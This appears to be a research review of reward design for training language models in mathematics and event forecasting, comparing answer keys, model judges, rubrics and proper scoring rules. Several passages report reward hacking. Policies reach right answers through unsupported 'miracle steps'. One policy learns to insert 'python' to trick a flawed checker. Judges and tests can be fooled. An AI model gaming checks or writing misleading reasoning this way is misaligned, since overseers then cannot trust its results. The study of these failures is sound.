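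Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. To their surprise, its predictions matched people's labels for the steps better than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on. Among policies that hadn't trained on human solutions, reinforcement learning against this kind of reward model cut the share of flawed solutions to 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for the best policy trained directly on final answers.

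In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) moved to harder problems and collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They used reward models to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, a reward model trained on step labels picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers. They never trained the model that wrote the solutions on either reward, so the experiment shows which reward model is better at choosing between solutions but not which reward is better for training.

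### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Within about a year, training on answer keys then took models from poor to nearly perfect scores in contests such as AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs, and accepted other proofs with obvious flaws.

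Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using an answer key and read its solutions. One problem asked for every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, a jump the researchers call a "miracle step". It checked this pair for the number 1 and declared it the only solution.

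The model may have memorized the answers. Mang and colleagues made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems on which it had made a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems on which its reasoning was flawed in other ways. This is only a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that some answers may have been easy to guess.

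Larger models of the time also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 problems that the small model had got right only through flawed reasoning, GPT-5 got 29 right, 4 of them with flawed solutions, and o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them with flawed solutions. The problems were chosen to invite shortcuts, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *FAPO* that, in three models, 20–40% of the attempts that reached the right answer contained flawed reasoning, as judged by a larger model. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the answer key, its accuracy rose steadily during training, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

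*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding correct answers should also favour sound reasoning, assuming that sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the attempts are sound, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.6. Sound attempts earn 0.3 more than that on average and unsound ones 0.3 less, so training makes sound reasoning more common. When the team checked the reasoning as well as the answers, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for correct answers beat its untrained version at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024.

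But the theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one class, and training can favour one shortcut within that class while discouraging the rest. If recalling a memorized answer gives the right result 95% of the time and an honest derivation 70%, the key rewards recall more. That would explain why flawed reasoning persisted in Ding and colleagues' run. The key discourages bad reasoning that leads to wrong answers, but it gives sound and flawed solutions the same reward when both end in the right number.

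### Grading the reasoning

Mang and colleagues replaced the key with a judge and kept the other settings the same. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem and trained a small reward model to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. After 200 training steps, they gave each policy 1,024 attempts at every problem in the 2024 AIME. The policy trained on the key found at least one solution with a right answer and sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the policy trained on the marking schemes. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Slips that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

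In the final evaluation, Gemini also decided which solutions were sound. People who checked its verdicts found no bias towards the policy trained on its marking schemes. But Gemini was a much stronger model than the policy, and Mang and colleagues couldn't afford to test how well it would have judged without the marking schemes. Some of the gain may therefore come from Gemini's knowledge of mathematics.

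Ding and colleagues kept the key and added a penalty. A sound solution with the right answer earns 1, a flawed one with the right answer 0, and a wrong answer −1. Their training method compares each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, so the effect of that 0 changes as the policy improves. For example:

| Attempts in a group of ten | Average reward | A flawed solution's reward, relative to the average |
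|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 6 wrong | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 6 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.4 | −0.4 |

In Ding and colleagues' design, training encourages solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and discourages them afterwards. They chose this design after trying to treat flawed solutions the same as wrong answers, which gave better final results but slower progress at first. Some reward for flawed solutions seems to help a weak policy, because they may be the best it can produce.

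Proofs often have no final number to check. Shao and colleagues, at DeepSeek, had mathematicians score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a model to predict those scores and used it as the judge. The judge earned a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ was the mathematicians' score and $s'$ was its own. This repeated the original problem, because the judge could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults were real. That model rated the quality of the judge's criticism from 0 to 1, and the average rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores became no less accurate.

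The policy wrote a proof and then graded it. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and honesty of the self-assessment counted for 24%. If the proof was worthless, the policy could still earn 24% of the maximum reward by grading it as worthless and correctly explaining why, but it earned nothing if it graded the proof as perfect. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad using a long search over many candidate proofs. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the judge used to train the policy.

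### A judge that never saw the answers

The most direct comparison of a judge with an answer key is by Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, in several runs that differed only in the reward. Each run lasted 100 steps, and at each step the policy wrote eight solutions to each of 32 problems.

Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model built by FuturixAI, the company where they work. It reads a problem and a solution and gives the probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any text. They ask twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and average the results because models tend to favour an option for its position. They then adjust the average $p$ with

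$$r = \sigma\big(a \log \tfrac{p}{1-p} + b\big)$$

The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept both values fixed. The values were about 1.04 and −0.56, which turn a stated 0.80 into a reward of 0.71. The judge never saw the answer key for the training problems.

For comparison, they used the answer key, a random reward, and an ordinary judge built from the same model as FuturixAI's judge. The random reward matters because Qwen models sometimes improve at mathematics even when the reward carries no information. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on MATH500, which contains 500 competition problems, and on two years of AIME.

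| Training reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Random | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% |

Training with the calibrated judge raised the MATH500 score by 4.65 points, and training with the random reward raised it by 0.65. The 95% interval for the difference between the calibrated judge and the answer key runs from 1.75 points in the key's favour to 1.5 points in the judge's. Both the judge and the key lengthened the policy's average solution from 837 tokens to about 1,050. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, the judge raised accuracy from 44.8% to 51.7%.

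Theory predicts this result when the overseer has at least as much knowledge as the policy. The judge was about 15 times the policy's size and only had to mark the final answer right or wrong, so it could work out nearly anything the policy could. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy.

Across all 25,600 solutions from the run, the judge's average reward stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy hadn't learned to fool it. The judge's calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.074, about half the ordinary judge's 0.141. But the policies trained with the two judges differed in accuracy by 1.3 points, which was within the margin of error. In 57% of the groups, all eight solutions were right or all eight were wrong, which left little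 for a better judge to improve.

The judge did less well on problems that the policy mostly failed. Agnihotri and Kapoor picked 1,758 training problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts and trained new policies on them for 50 steps. The judge now also gave partial credit. It estimated the fraction of the solution that came before the first error, $g$, and the reward became

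$$r + (1 - r) \times 0.5 \times g$$

| Training reward, hard problems only | MATH500 | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| Calibrated judge with partial credit | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Answer key | 75.3% | 50.6% |
| Answer key, with the judge's partial credit for wrong answers | 75.7% | 52.1% |

The differences between the three trained policies aren't statistically significant. Agnihotri and Kapoor nevertheless think the judge was weaker than the key here, because accuracy on the training problems was also lower. They blame overconfidence, since the judge gave answers a 28% chance of being right on average, when only 17% were.

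The harm came from a narrower gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which averaged 0.73 and 0.41, where the answer key would have given 1 and 0. Overestimating every solution to a problem by the same amount would have cancelled out. Some of the narrowing was deliberate, because partial credit raises the reward for wrong answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the shortfall came from the judge's mistakes. A smaller gap also slows learning, and this policy was still improving when training stopped.

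Partial credit did contain information. In a test on 800 failed solutions, the original policy restarted each one just before the step the judge had marked as the first error, and again just after it. The policy reached the right answer 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it. With a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. Partial credit is useful when every attempt at a problem fails, because a plain answer key scores them all zero and the policy learns nothing.

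Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each version only once, and testing the same policy twice gave MATH500 scores almost a point apart. They trained policies only on mathematics. For programming problems, they had the judge score existing answers, and only 74% of those it rated above 0.9 were correct, probably because it read the code without running it. 100 training steps may also be too few for a policy to find a judge's weaknesses, as Kenton and colleagues' policy eventually did.

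### How a right-or-wrong reward pays for guessing

Training with an answer key can also teach a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer, even if the key contains no mistakes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Guessing a random date for someone's birthday, for example, earns about 1/365 on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests of language models scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Answer-key training usually rewards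 answers the same way.

Replacing the answer key with a judge wouldn't remove this incentive to guess. A perfectly calibrated judge, asked for the chance that the date is right, would also give the guess 1/365 and "I don't know" zero. The incentive comes from the scoring scale, which scores a confident wrong answer no lower than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns

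$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 80% sure does better to abstain. Their proposal is mainly for tests, though the same arithmetic would work as a training reward.

### Paying for honest confidence

Another remedy is to have the policy state its confidence $q$ along with its answer, and to score both. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the squared difference between $q$ and the result $c$, where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty is

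$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The policy can't change the last term by misstating its confidence, and the first term is smallest when $q = p$. The score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that honest probabilities do best on average.

Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole. A policy that gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% confidence has a penalty of zero, while one that honestly reports a 50% chance has a penalty of 0.25. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding the usual point for a right answer:

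$$R = c - (q - c)^2, \qquad E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The policy still does best by reporting its confidence honestly. Doing so now earns $p^2$, so the policy should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong reward | Combined reward, honest confidence | Combined reward, claiming certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
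| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The policy still gains slightly by offering an answer that is unlikely to be correct, but only if it labels the answer as unlikely. Users can then ignore answers below the confidence level they need.

Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for proper scoring rules with bounded penalties, if the point for correctness carries enough weight. It can fail with the logarithmic score, whose penalties are unbounded. An honest policy whose answer has probability $p$ of being right would then earn $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$ on average, which is below zero for any uncertain answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The policy would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and report zero confidence, which earns zero.

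The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the remaining text often left the answer uncertain.

| Training reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
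|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward made the model's confidence far more accurate but lowered its accuracy on the task itself by about one point. In a separate run on mathematics, calibration error was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with the ordinary one, and accuracy was almost the same. On other kinds of tests, training with the ordinary reward made the model more overconfident.

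The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards had not been trained to state its confidence, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. Prompting it to reason about its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate model trained to predict whether its answers were right had an error of 0.07 on the same task and 0.24 on the others. Much of the information needed to estimate confidence was therefore available in the questions and answers, but the right-or-wrong reward gave no incentive to report it. Even with the combined reward, the model sometimes stated high confidence in two contradictory answers to the same question.

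### Mistakes in keys and tests

These rewards all assume that the key is right and that the program reads answers correctly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found many failures of both kinds. A simple checker may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". In an audit of 226,000 answers rejected by checkers, 38.5% were correct. On MATH500, a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and accepted no wrong answers, while a language-model checker produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

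Tests of computer code more often err by accepting bad work. When researchers gave a popular set of programming problems 80 times as many tests, models' scores fell by up to 29%. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. Developers had screened its problems, but an automated attacker still found a fix known to be incorrect that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled. OpenAI also reported that many of the benchmark's tests it audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's 2026 page on the benchmark.

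An answer key can be wrong because it records someone's earlier judgement. A person worked out the answer, or decided what a program should do and wrote tests for it. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that 11% of the reference solutions in one set of programming problems are wrong, as are about 20% of the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. Even a computer-checked proof establishes only the formal statement, which someone may have mistranslated from the original problem.

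The effect on training depends on the kind of error. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, at random. Wrong answers then earn $\rho^+$ on average and right ones $1 - \rho^-$, so the advantage of being right shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Training still moves in the right direction as long as $J$ is above zero, though more slowly. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a $J$ of 0.2. The policy reached 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. Some models are less robust, and one collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

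Errors that a policy can trigger are much worse. In another experiment, researchers altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that the word "python" made it accept a wrong answer. The policy learned to use the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with an accurate checker. A similar flaw that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the trick didn't bring enough reward.

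A checker that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers can still be worse for training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as policies get stronger, while checkers based on language models are more accurate on fixed tests but easier for a policy to fool. *TinyV* (2025) keeps the rules and adds a model to recover correct answers that the rules reject.

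*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers generally can't tell from what they observe in ordinary answer-key training whether the checker is accepting wrong answers. The reward could be rising because the model's answers are improving or because the model is getting better at fooling the checker. The paper proposes auditing some of the answers separately and using the findings to correct the training signal, which makes training depend partly on an overseer's judgement again.

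In software, even perfect tests would measure only part of what matters. A fix can pass every test and still duplicate code that the project already has, or be so tangled that nobody can safely change it later. Maintainers also look for these faults when deciding whether to accept a fix, but a reward based only on passing tests does not penalize them.

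## Training experiments on forecasting real events

A right answer in mathematics always earns its reward if the answer key is correct, but a sound forecast can earn less than a worse one. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score (lower is better) of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. The 0.7 forecast is therefore better on average, but if the event doesn't happen, it scores 0.49 and the 0.5 forecast still scores 0.25.

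This luck doesn't change which forecast is best on average, but it does affect how long it takes to find out. If $p$ is the true chance and a rival forecasts $q$, an honest forecast of $p$ beats the rival by $(q-p)^2$ on average. That advantage has a standard deviation of $2|q-p|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ from one question to the next, so it equals two standard errors after

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{(q-p)^2}$$

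independent questions of the same kind. Showing that 0.7 is better than 0.5 takes 84 questions, and showing that it is better than 0.6 takes 336.

### Training on what happened

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Traders there buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. For each question, the researchers picked a date while the market was open, showed the model news headlines from before that date, and based its reward on the Brier score. The model saw each question once, in chronological order. A larger run added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles. The researchers tested the models on 1,265 later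 questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained on results, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Some of the gain came from combining seven forecasts, but a model trained on only the original 10,000 questions already scored 0.199.

An earlier version had become far too confident. It put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers blamed a step in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method they had started with. GRPO samples several forecasts for the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table uses an invented example to show how that division affects four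 forecasts of an event with a 70% chance.

| Forecast | Relative reward if it happens | Relative reward if it doesn't | Average | Average after the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 | +0.29 |
| 0.8 | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 | +0.42 |

Without the division, 0.7 does best, as it should. When the event doesn't happen, the four rewards are far apart, so dividing by their spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the gains when the event does happen. Training then favours 0.8. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 8%, but the model began to mix Chinese into its English and write gibberish, which they had to penalize separately. A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if the training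 algorithm distorts it. The choice of rule also matters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that five proper rules, applied to the same model and data, produced forecasters with different strengths.

The gains were larger in Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), *Future-as-Label*, which trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news, using the logarithmic score as the reward. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. On another 500 generated questions, its Brier score improved from 0.243 to 0.198. The trained model beat an untrained model seven times its size on both sets. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained 32B model made little difference, so extra sampling doesn't explain the gain.

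In both of those studies, the researchers chose what the model read. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model search for its own evidence while training on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, with market prices hidden. On 265 later questions, training cut its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share it answered from 79% to nearly all. Its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, the best of four commercial models tested, but answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The researchers had picked questions on which traders were undecided, yet market prices still scored 0.189.

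A forecaster can't influence most of the events it forecasts, so it has little chance to tamper with the result in the way Farquhar and colleagues feared. But it may be able to look the result up, because these researchers trained on events that had already happened. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, filtered pages by date, and had Claude Haiku judge whether each remaining page revealed the answer. Their actual-quality reward therefore still depended on an overseer's judgement to screen out leaked answers.

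*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a way to avoid such leaks by asking about events whose outcomes are not yet known. The system writes about 2,000 questions a day, stores the policy's attempts, and trains on each attempt once the outcome is known. This delays training, and the policy may have changed by then. A large supply of questions is also not enough by itself. In *Curating the Future*, training directly on questions generated from the news made models worse, and the questions became useful only after careful curation.

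### Evidence that no judge had

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues argue that outcomes provide a training signal that a model acting as judge cannot. The judge works from the same information the forecaster had, and it can pass its own biases on to the policy. An event's outcome adds evidence that nobody had when the policy made its forecast.

Enough results can therefore correct a mistake that the policy and the judge share. Suppose both estimate that companies launch products on the announced date 80% of the time, when the true rate is 60%. Scored against results, forecasts of 0.8 will receive an average penalty 0.04 higher than forecasts of 0.6. After 96 launches, that difference equals two standard errors.

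Turtel and colleagues still needed a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to determine from later news what had happened. Its mistakes could add noise or skew the data, but because it was not given the forecasts, the policy could not learn to influence its answers.

Scoring forecasts by their results can, however, reward research that a competent judge would reject. Afifi and colleagues published a record in which their trained policy forecast, as of June 11, 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. After the leak filter blocked two pages it tried to open, the policy searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign and listed what he might do "if elected 2024" as an open question. It submitted a probability of 20%. The market resolved to "no", so the forecast would earn 0.96 out of 1 under the training formula. Anyone reading the record could see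 that the policy had the date wrong by more than a year.

### True odds, market prices and coin flips

Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), came closest to comparing the two kinds of reward directly. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. Levy rewarded one copy of a small Qwen model for coming close to the true answer. For a second copy, Levy set the target by flipping a weighted coin, so if the answer was 40, the target was 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. Levy rewarded a third copy only for writing its answer in the right format.

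After 512 examples, the first copy gave the original answer about 75% of the time. The coin-flip copies averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, and the copy rewarded only for format got about 67.5%. With so few examples, training on chance results was no better than giving the model no information about the answers. The first copy's reward is what an overseer who knew the exact odds would give, so the experiment shows how much a perfect judge can help, but not how well a fallible one would do.

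Nobody knows the true odds of a real event, so Levy used Polymarket prices as a substitute. The price is a judged reward because it is the traders' collective estimate. After training on 512 heavily traded questions, small models' forecasts were closer to the market's than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were, but the experiment didn't test whether the models predicted events better. When Levy instead trained models on actual results, with Wikipedia as the source, the models ended up answering 50% to every question.

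In October 2026, Levy added a note to the thesis saying that the training method had divided rewards by the group's spread, which weakened the findings about results. That flaw tends to push forecasts towards 0 or 1, so it doesn't obviously explain why the models settled at 50%. But Turtel and colleagues got gains from 10,000 questions, so Levy's failure wasn't inevitable.

The essay *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* describes switching the training reward from market prices to actual outcomes. Training on prices was steadier and brought fast improvement on heavily traded questions, but the improvement carried over poorly to other kinds. The author suspects that the model had learned to find other people's forecasts online, which doesn't work for questions that few people discuss. A survey by Xu and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting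 and Prediction*, describes the choice between outcome and market rewards as a trade-off between variance and bias.

### Rewarding the research

Chai and colleagues, whose variance theorem makes the case for scoring research one segment at a time, also trained a forecaster without using results at all. They called it DeepForecaster and built it from Qwen3.6, another model with 35 billion parameters. Whenever the agent finishes a line of inquiry, it can write its current probabilities, evidence, search history and remaining tasks into a notebook and clear everything else from its working memory. This ends a segment, and a judge, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, then scores it under five headings:

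- **Search:** whether the agent looked for information that could change the forecast, and stopped when further searching added little.
- **Evidence:** whether it checked that sources were reliable, current and independent of one another.
- **Inference:** whether it separated facts from assumptions and considered other ways events could go.
- **Probability:** whether the number followed from the evidence.
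- **History:** whether the notebook recorded the findings faithfully, including any that conflicted.

Each heading has three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is the share of available points earned. A segment with 22 points out of 30 earns 0.73. A fabricated fact, a distorted notebook or a drift to the wrong date or event earns −1 for the whole segment. The judge's instructions forbid it from making its own forecast or guessing the result. The training questions resolved only after training, so neither the judge nor the policy could look up the answers.

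A test question about Airbnb shows the kind of research such a judge can reward. The agent had to forecast whether the company's shares would reach $188 in a particular week. It found a reported high of $189.33 and put the chance at 98%. It then discovered that only prices after the market's creation counted, checked the market price, and eventually lowered its forecast to 45%. The correct answer was "no". A judge could have rewarded the agent for checking the rules as soon as it did so.

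Chai and colleagues first taught the model to use the notebook by training it on 4,730 example segments, which GLM-5.2 had screened for invented or contradictory claims. They then trained it on 680 questions with the rubric as the reward, using either GRPO or PPO, an older algorithm with a learned critic. They tested it on ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and on Polymarket-Sim, their own set of markets due to resolve the next day. The table gives Brier scores.

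| Version | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket-Sim, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no notebook | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with notebook | Not tested | 0.193 |
| With notebook, after examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Market price | Not given | 0.134 |

The PPO version had the best Brier score of all the models compared on both tests, ahead of some with over a trillion parameters. Its confident forecasts also became more reliable. All 26 of its Polymarket-Sim forecasts with at least 90% confidence were right, while the untrained model was right on 77% of its forecasts above 80% confidence. Training can therefore improve forecasts without showing the policy how any event turned out.

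The rubric's share of the improvement varied greatly between the two tests. On Polymarket-Sim, the Brier score improved by a total of 0.074, with 0.028 coming from the notebook, 0.031 from the examples, and only 0.015 from PPO training with the rubric. If two versions' forecasts typically differ by 0.15, the difference in their scores over 126 questions has a standard error of about 0.013 due to luck, so the 0.015 gain could easily be chance. On ForecastBench, the rubric accounts for 0.041 of the total improvement of 0.047, which is harder to attribute to luck.

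The agents could also find market prices during their research. The rubric allows a forecast to start from a market price, so training with it may have taught the policy to look prices up and rely on them. One trained agent raised its forecast from 4% to 95% after finding several pieces of evidence, including a high price on Polymarket. Afifi and colleagues found that hiding the price worsened the Brier scores of their own 35-billion-parameter models by about 0.04. Copying the price would have scored about 0.134 on Polymarket-Sim, better than any agent there.

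Chai and colleagues argue that outcomes are too slow and noisy to be a good reward, but none of the runs in their main results or ablations trained the same model on outcomes. Their ablations vary the notebook, the examples and the algorithm, while every reinforcement learning run uses the rubric. When they trained the original model with PPO and no notebook, giving a single rubric score to each whole attempt, its Brier score on Polymarket-Sim worsened from 0.221 to about 0.238, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 65%. With GRPO instead of PPO, the same setup improved the Brier score to about 0.162. The rubric's effect depends heavily on how developers use it, so the success of the PPO version with the notebook can't be credited to the rubric alone.

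Comparing results across studies can't fill the gap. Chai and colleagues and Afifi and colleagues trained closely related models, which scored 0.147 and 0.254 respectively. But Chai and colleagues' model forecast events a day ahead with access to market prices, while Afifi and colleagues' model forecast events 7 to 90 days ahead without them.

### Whether sound research gives correct forecasts

Both sides' arguments depend on how strongly good reasoning correlates with correct forecasts. If the correlation is nearly perfect, rewarding correct forecasts is a good way to reward good reasoning, but if there is no correlation, improving the reasoning won't improve the forecasts.

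In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) collected 345 resolved questions and had a model work out, after the fact, which events had led to each result. They tested six models on 120 of the questions, giving them only news from before a simulated date. They excluded questions whose answers a model might have seen in training, which left 525 forecasts for each setup. They measured how many of an agent's sources also appeared in the after-the-fact analysis, and how many of the five most important events the agent had identified.

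| What the agent could do | Relevant sources, correct forecasts | Relevant sources, incorrect forecasts | Key events, correct forecasts | Key events, incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map causes, without searching | — | — | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search | 63.7% | 61.5% | — | — |
| Search and map causes | 62.6% | 48.0% | 10.8% | 8.0% |

The link was weak except in the last setup, where correct forecasts drew on clearly better sources. Even there, agents that both searched and mapped causes were less accurate than agents that only searched (64% versus 69%). They identified more of the key events than agents that only mapped causes, so they could find relevant evidence and still estimate probabilities poorly.

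This measure is affected by hindsight, because the model that picked the key events knew the result and looked for events that explained it. A forecaster who gave proper weight to strong evidence for something that narrowly failed to happen could lose marks for it. The true link between reasoning and accuracy may therefore be weaker than it appears in the last row. People who reviewed 492 of the events in the analyses also rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the claim.

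Chai and colleagues checked 150 forecasting attempts by advanced agents, on 30 live Polymarket questions, for mistakes such as overstated evidence or unsupported changes in probability. The agents picked the right side about as often in attempts with mistakes as in attempts without them. Chai and colleagues conclude that results can't reveal flawed reasoning.

The same finding also raises a doubt about their rubric, because if such mistakes don't affect accuracy, penalizing them won't produce more accurate forecasts. But the check is too small to settle whether they do. If half of the 150 attempts contained mistakes, and the true accuracy was 65% with mistakes and 75% without, the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors. Attempts at the same question also share a result, so they provide even less evidence than 150 separate questions would. And counting only whether a forecast fell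 on the right side of 50% misses much of the harm that bad reasoning can do. If an event has a 60% chance, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.95 are right equally often, but the second has a worse expected Brier score (0.36 rather than 0.24).

### What a decisive comparison would need

Researchers would have to train copies of the same model, with the same questions, notebook, tools and amount of computing, to find out which reward teaches better forecasting. One copy would get the rubric reward, one the Brier score of its forecasts against the actual results, and one a mixture of the two. A fourth, rewarded only for submitting a valid forecast, would show how much improvement comes from practice with the tools. Xu and colleagues call for similar matching of data, model and computing power when comparing ways to improve calibration. Each version would need several training runs, because Levy's results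 changed markedly with the coin flips.

The researchers would also have to hide market prices from the agents and test the agents on many more questions. If two policies' forecasts typically differ by 0.15, it takes about 900 independent questions for a true difference of 0.01 in Brier score to equal two standard errors. The 1,265 questions that Turtel and colleagues used in 2025 would be enough, but with the 126 in Polymarket-Sim, the difference would have to be about 0.027 to reach that threshold. People who didn't know the results should also grade a sample of the research, to check whether the outcome-trained policy had learned to guess well from poor evidence and whether the rubric-trained one had learned to write what GLM-5.2 scores highly.

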